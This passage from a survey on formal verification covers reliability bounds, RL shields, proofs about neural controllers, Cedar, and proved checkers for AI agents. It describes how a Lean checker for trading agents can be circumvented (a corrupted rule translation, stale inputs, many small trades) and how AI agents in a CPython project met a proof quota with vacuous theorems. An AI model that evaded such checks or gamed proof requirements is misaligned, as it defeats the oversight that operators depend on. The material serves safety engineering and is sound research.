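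DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, sets out how a proof can count as evidence. Developers can use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests if they justify the method and state its assumptions, but they still have to run tests on the real hardware. DO-333 gives no method for converting a proof into a failure probability.

Aviation guidelines also give credit for pairing a controller with a checker. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a system that needs Level A assurance can combine a Level C controller with a Level A checker. Developers can then concentrate their most expensive work on the checker, which is the smaller program.

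The British nuclear safety principles published in 2006 recommended that assessors assume a probability of at least 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. Littlewood and Rushby took their value for C from this recommendation. Under such a limit, even a flawless proof of the secondary system at a plant like Sizewell B couldn't support a claim that the two systems together fail less than once in 100,000 demands. The limit allows for mistakes that nobody has thought of, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are.

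### Objections to a probability of perfection

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no statistical method can establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. They also rejected the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, because experiments can't confirm independence at such low rates.

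The two-channel bound doesn't need that assumption, and testing can establish a PA as low as about 10⁻⁴. But no test can measure PB directly. Suppose an assessor gives a checker a 10% chance of having a fault that makes it fail on one demand in 1,000. After 5,000 tests without a failure, that chance falls to less than 0.1%. If the possible fault affects only one demand in ten million, the same tests barely change the 10% estimate. A proof can exclude rare faults as well as common ones, so it is most useful for the rare faults that testing is unlikely to reveal, but the size of PB still depends on how much the assessor trusts the proof.

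The record of earlier products may provide better evidence. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses that record to support a value for PB, but someone must still judge which earlier products are similar enough. Another approach is to ask for less than perfection. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, works with a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability is so small that it is practically equivalent to perfection.

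The number C can also be criticized because it combines real shared faults with links between an assessor's beliefs. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a way to avoid using C. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is too. The chance that at least one of these claims is wrong is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, however the beliefs are linked. The assessor can therefore be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

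This result puts no limit on the failure probability in the remaining 15% of cases. If the system were certain to fail in those cases, its overall probability of failure would be about 0.15.

Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, found a problem with the original derivation's worst-case assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. If A fails on one demand during operation and B handles it correctly, the assumption implies that B is perfect, so the assessor would become certain that the system can never fail. The assumption is cautious for calculating a bound in advance, but it can become far too optimistic if the assessor keeps using it to learn from failures. Popov confirms that it remains cautious as long as neither channel has failed.

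## Proved checkers for AI controllers and agents

To use the bound for a controller with a checker, assessors need to know how often the controller fails, but they don't need a proof about how it works. This makes the design attractive when the controller is a neural network, which computes its output using weights, which are numbers set during training. A large network has billions of weights, and engineers usually can't say what any one of them stands for, so they can't divide the network into blocks and prove each one separately, as the Darlington team did with its software.

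A large network often has no complete specification either, since nobody can write down the right response to every possible camera image. For both reasons, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends concentrating proof on the parts around the network. Its run-time design uses the arrangement Sha described for the Boeing 777, with a neural network as the complex controller and a verified safe controller as the backup.

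The checker still needs inputs that its policy can use. A self-driving car's camera supplies pixels, and another neural network may have to turn them into a list of objects and positions. If that network misses a pedestrian, the checker gets wrong input, as it would from a broken sensor. Zheng and colleagues want such networks to report "unknown" when they are too uncertain, so that the rest of the system can respond cautiously.

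### Shielding

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns to favour the actions that earn more. Some of the actions it tries may be dangerous. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed computing a checker, called a shield, in advance to restrict the program's actions during and after training.

One of their experiments used a simulated water tank that holds 100 litres. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Users draw up to 1 litre a second whether it is open or closed. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The shield comes from four steps:

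1. Engineers write a model of what could happen after each action. It must include every possible flow, but not how likely each one is.
2. They write the safety rule in a formal language.
3. An algorithm starts with all the states that satisfy the rule. It removes any state where every available action could lead outside the set, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove.
4. The shield allows an action only if all its possible results are inside the remaining set.

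For the tank, the limits are easy to work out by hand. Opening the valve commits the learner to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres, so it is safe only below 94 litres. The same reasoning gives the other limits, where "keep" applies once the three seconds are over:

| Action | Allowed when the tank holds |
|---|---|
| Open the valve | Less than 94 litres |
| Keep it open | Less than 98 litres |
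| Close the valve | More than 3 litres |
| Keep it closed | More than 1 litre |

The learner always has at least one safe action. The final set of states is an invariant, like v² ≤ 2bd for the braking checker, but here an algorithm finds it. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less than a second. A shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it.

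Shielding can also speed up learning. In 2020, Nils Jansen and colleagues used shields that limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. In tests that included the arcade game Pac-Man, shielded learners needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes.

The guarantee depends on the model. If the pipe can deliver 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the total to 102. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of variables, so the algorithm may not finish for a complicated plant.

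A shielded learner may also not learn to avoid dangerous actions, because the shield blocks them before they have consequences. Its own failure rate, FA in the risk formula, could then be much higher than that of a controller trained without a shield, and a fault in the shield would be more dangerous. Designers can reduce this problem by penalising the learner whenever the shield intervenes.

### A proof about a car with a neural controller

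Some neural networks are small enough to include in the proof. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each time step, a network receives the last two readings of the car's sideways position and outputs a change in its sideways velocity. The theorem is that the car never leaves the road if the wind changes by at most 1 unit per step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 units.

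The proof has two parts, joined by a condition on the network. If s₀ and s are the previous and current readings, both within 3.25 units of the centre of the road, then the network's output c must satisfy

|c + 2s − s₀| < 1.25

An automatic solver for neural networks proves that this network meets the condition. A proof assistant then proves that any controller meeting the condition keeps the car on the road, so the second proof does not use the network's weights.

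The reasoning behind the second part is short. Suppose the car's last two positions were x₀ and x. If the wind and steering stayed the same, it would move by x − x₀ again and reach 2x − x₀. A wind change g and the network's output c make this

next position = 2x − x₀ + c + g

By the condition, c = −2s + s₀ + r, where r is less than 1.25 in size. Each reading is the true position plus an error, so s = x + e and s₀ = x₀ + e₀. After substitution, the positions cancel:

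next position = r + g − 2e + e₀

The terms on the right can add up to at most 1.25 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 3, and the edge of the road is 3 units from the centre. The same argument applies at every step, so it covers journeys of any length. There is no margin, so with a sensor error of 0.3 units, the total could reach 3.15 and the proof would fail.

The 2024 work on neural controllers in differential dynamic logic also split its proofs into two parts, but people had to join them on paper. Daggitt and colleagues use the Vehicle language to generate both the solver's query and the proof assistant's assumption from one specification, which removes one opportunity for error. The solver becomes part of the trusted base, so the proof relies on it being correct. The team proved the car theorem in four proof assistants, then used Rocq to prove the safety of a medical device whose state changes continuously.

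Other methods check a network while the system runs. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) do this for a neural certificate, a learned function that serves as an invariant, in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*. Checking the certificate in advance means covering every state, which takes 10¹² points on a grid with 100 points for each of six variables. Checking it along a single path through those states might take only 100 points.

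Their monitor therefore works out which states the system could soon reach and checks the certificate only on those states. If the check fails, the monitor issues a warning before the system enters the region where the check failed. The check has to finish within one time step, and the system needs a safe fallback. With a full proof, by contrast, engineers would know before installation whether the certificate was sound.

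### Cedar

A software agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, such as sending an email or buying shares, for other software to carry out. The agent usually sends each action as a structured request, so a checker can read exactly what the action is. Authorisation systems already check such requests from people and ordinary programs.

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon for writing authorisation policies. A Cedar policy permits or forbids certain requests, depending on who is making them, what the action is and what it affects. Cedar denies a request unless some policy permits it, and a single matching "forbid" overrides any number of permissions. A miniature version in Lean looks like this:

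```lean
structure Policy (R : Type) where
  forbids : Bool
  applies : R → Bool

def allowed {R : Type} (ps : List (Policy R)) (r : R) : Bool :=
  ps.any (fun p => !p.forbids && p.applies r) &&
  !ps.any (fun p => p.forbids && p.applies r)

theorem forbid_wins {R : Type} (ps : List (Policy R)) (r : R)
    (p : Policy R) (hp : p ∈ ps)
    (hf : p.forbids = true) (ha : p.applies r = true) :
    allowed ps r = false := by
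  have h : ps.any (fun p => p.forbids && p.applies r) = true :=
    List.any_eq_true.mpr ⟨p, hp, by simp [hf, ha]⟩
  simp [allowed, h]
```

The theorem holds for any list of policies in any order. Amazon's Lean model includes a proof of the same property for the full language. The model also covers the validator, which checks policies for certain errors before anyone uses them.

The deployed program is written in Rust, so the Lean theorems don't apply to it directly. Amazon uses differential testing to check that the program agrees with the Lean model, running both on the same random policies and requests and comparing their answers, much as researchers used Csmith to compare compilers. The Lean model is fast enough to make this practical. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) cites averages of 5 microseconds per test for the model and 7 for the Rust code.

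In 2024, Craig Disselkoen and colleagues at Amazon reported that they had found four bugs in the validator while working on the proofs. They found another 21 through differential testing and through random property tests of parts that had no Lean model. A team that relied only on the proofs could therefore have deployed a program with many bugs. The link between the Lean model and the deployed code is also weaker than the corresponding link in Scott and colleagues' CopilotVerifier, which is proved.

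Cedar also cannot check whether a company's policies are sensible. If the policies permit an agent to delete every customer record, even a flawless implementation of Cedar will allow the deletion.

### Checking an agent's trades with Lean

Rashie proposes a checker for AI agents that trade on financial markets. A compliance officer writes a rule in English, such as a ban on trades larger than 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, translates the rule into Lean, and the translation is stored once it compiles.

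When the agent requests a trade, a program called the orchestrator intercepts the request. It combines the trade's details with current information, such as the available capital, into a statement that the trade obeys every rule. If Lean's kernel accepts a proof of this statement, the trade goes ahead. Otherwise the system blocks it, so a trade that obeys every rule would still be blocked if the system failed to find a proof.

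The proposal includes no trial of its own. Rashie cites Cedar's 5 microseconds as evidence that the method is fast, but that is the time to run a compiled Lean function, not to build a proof and check it in the kernel. For the 10% rule, a proof for every trade seems unnecessary. The firm could prove a short comparison function correct once, like the braking checker, and then run it on each trade.

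Rashie identifies the translation into Lean as the main weakness. An attacker who influences the translation could make it represent a forbidden action with the symbol for a permitted one, and the kernel would then accept the proof. The paper recommends a fixed table linking English terms to Lean symbols, and a trial period in which people compare the system's decisions with those of compliance staff. This would also help with honest mistakes.

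Suppose the translation is perfect and the firm has $10 million available. The agent asks to buy 50,000 shares, and the orchestrator has an outdated price of $18 a share. The trade appears to be worth $900,000, which is under the limit, so the checker allows it. If the real price is $180, the firm spends $9 million even though the proof was valid, because the checker was given a false description of the trade.

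Even if every price is correct, the agent could make ten purchases of the same company's shares, each worth 10% of the capital available at that moment. Every purchase would obey the rule, but together they would commit 65% of the firm's capital to one company, because the rule limits single trades and doesn't account for the harm they can do in combination.

Large losses can build up in this way. Rashie mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012. The software made millions of mostly small trades, so a limit on the size of each trade would have done little to stop the loss. A rule capping the total could work better, but only if someone thinks to include it.

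### How AI changes the cost of proof

The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann forecast that AI would make formal verification far cheaper, because the proof checker would reject a model's mistakes and make it try again.

Evidence for this appeared within a year. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, each covering one entry point. Claude turned the tests' expected results into theorems about all inputs up to a certain size.

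EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 entry points, the compiled test program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, and the work took a few weeks.

The theorems describe RISC-V machine code, so the compiler doesn't have to be correct. They assume a particular model of Linux, a fixed memory budget and a single-threaded program. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says the proofs don't cover faults involving several threads, dynamically linked libraries or abnormal hardware behaviour. It also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, so some of the theorems are about repaired code.

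The proofs totaled about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 instructions needed roughly 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction. De Millo and colleagues were right that nobody would read proofs like these, but the kernel can check them.

A theorem that a program never crashes leaves most of its behaviour unverified. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs, which break a program's intended rules, rarely cause the failures that automatic tools look for. For example, a braking checker that always allows acceleration would still satisfy a no-crash theorem.

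Google DeepMind proved much richer properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs of secrecy and authentication that extend to the machine code. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, but people still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, more than the code of either Darlington shutdown system. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library.

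The project also tested its specifications. According to a report quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026), the work took four weeks, and the system could not verify older versions of Signal with known flaws. This is good evidence that the specifications exclude those flaws, but it can't show that they exclude undiscovered ones.

Such proofs may soon cover more kinds of processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes such a proof for a complete Linux program on x86, an instruction set that is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used.

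### Formalising CPython

A project on CPython, the program that runs most Python code, shows how easily proofs that take little effort to produce can become worthless. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy its functions into Lean and prove theorems about the copies. By November 2026, the agents had written 613,318 lines, including 18,898 theorems and lemmas.

For each function, an agent copied the code line by line, including its error messages, and ran the copy and the original Python on at least 50,000 difficult inputs to look for differences. The agent then proved a property of the copy, and a second agent tried to find faults in the work.

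At first the agents had to prove at least one theorem about every function. They did, but reviewers accepted fewer than half of the functions they examined. One typical theorem was that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero, which is also true of a function that always crashes. Reviewers therefore began to ask whether a broken version of the function could satisfy the same theorem. In one file, they accepted none of 142 functions in the first review and 135 in the fifth.

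Some theorems were strong and properly proved but did not hold for the real Python. In the copy of a function that writes data as JSON, for example, requests for memory always succeeded. Andrews and Zhang ran the accepted statements against real Python to catch such cases. When reviewers found a mistake in an accepted proof, they withdrew it and everything that depended on it, so the number of accepted functions sometimes fell.

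The work produced 418 bug reports. Most were minor, but about 55 concerned faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. The reviewers have accepted 4,071 functions, and the project puts its coverage of CPython at 16%. As with Cedar, only testing connects the Lean copy to the program people run.

To prove things about the copies, the agents had to specify what happens in unusual cases, which is how they found the bugs. A bug report is useful even if the surrounding proofs are incomplete, because anyone can confirm the bug by running Python.

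### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers hope to extend this approach to the effects of AI systems on the world. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, in which an AI system would come with a proof that it is safe, or a proved limit on the probability of harm. The proposal depends on three premises:

1. **An adequate world model.** A mathematical description predicts how the system's actions affect the world, with suitable allowance for uncertainty.
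2. **An adequate safety specification.** A formal statement rules out the effects that people need to avoid.
3. **A feasible verifier.** Someone can produce a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

For the braking checker, the world model is the description of the vehicle's motion, and the safety specification is that the vehicle never passes the stop point. Dalrymple and colleagues want to apply the same approach to far more complicated systems.

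Andrew Dickson raised the old objection that proofs apply only to symbols, and added that no engineered system today has a proof of its behaviour in the physical world. He gave the example of the Mars rover Perseverance, whose engineers used a formal tool to check the landing software for internal faults. This didn't prove that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and one analysis attributed only about a fifth of the risk to software.

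Dickson also argued that the most serious threats from AI are too complicated to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, he thought, someone would have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation had managed 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulation would need detailed measurements to start from. Researchers at Google had spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson didn't expect advanced AI to remove these obstacles before it became dangerous.

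One defender of the approach thought some of Dickson's criticism applied to stronger claims by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, but that he had misrepresented Dalrymple and colleagues. Their examples included a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens and a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, neither of which requires a simulated human body.

This answers the objection for devices of that kind. A synthesiser could contain a checker that compares each order with a list of forbidden sequences, and the comparison could readily be proved correct. But the checker could still allow a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. Narrowing the goal makes the world model simpler, but people then have to know which outcomes to forbid. Dickson's objection remains much stronger for threats such as misinformation, where the harm depends on how people react.

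Making proofs easier to produce mainly strengthens the third premise. The work on the libraries and on Signal suggests that AI can build proofs on a scale that was impractical when Dickson wrote. But those proofs concern software, whose behaviour follows from a processor's published rules, and no comparable rules exist for a human body or a worn brake pad. Tolmach and Klaus likewise think that the main difficulty has moved from proof to specification and modelling. Failed proofs can expose gaps in both, as they did for the European train protocol, but only for facts that someone has written into the model.

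The British research agency ARIA gave Dalrymple's ideas their largest test, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA originally planned to develop mathematical tools for world models and specifications, train AI to produce proved controllers, and try those controllers in areas such as energy networks. In late 2025, it dropped its plan to fund a new organisation for the machine-learning work and gave more emphasis to the mathematical tools.
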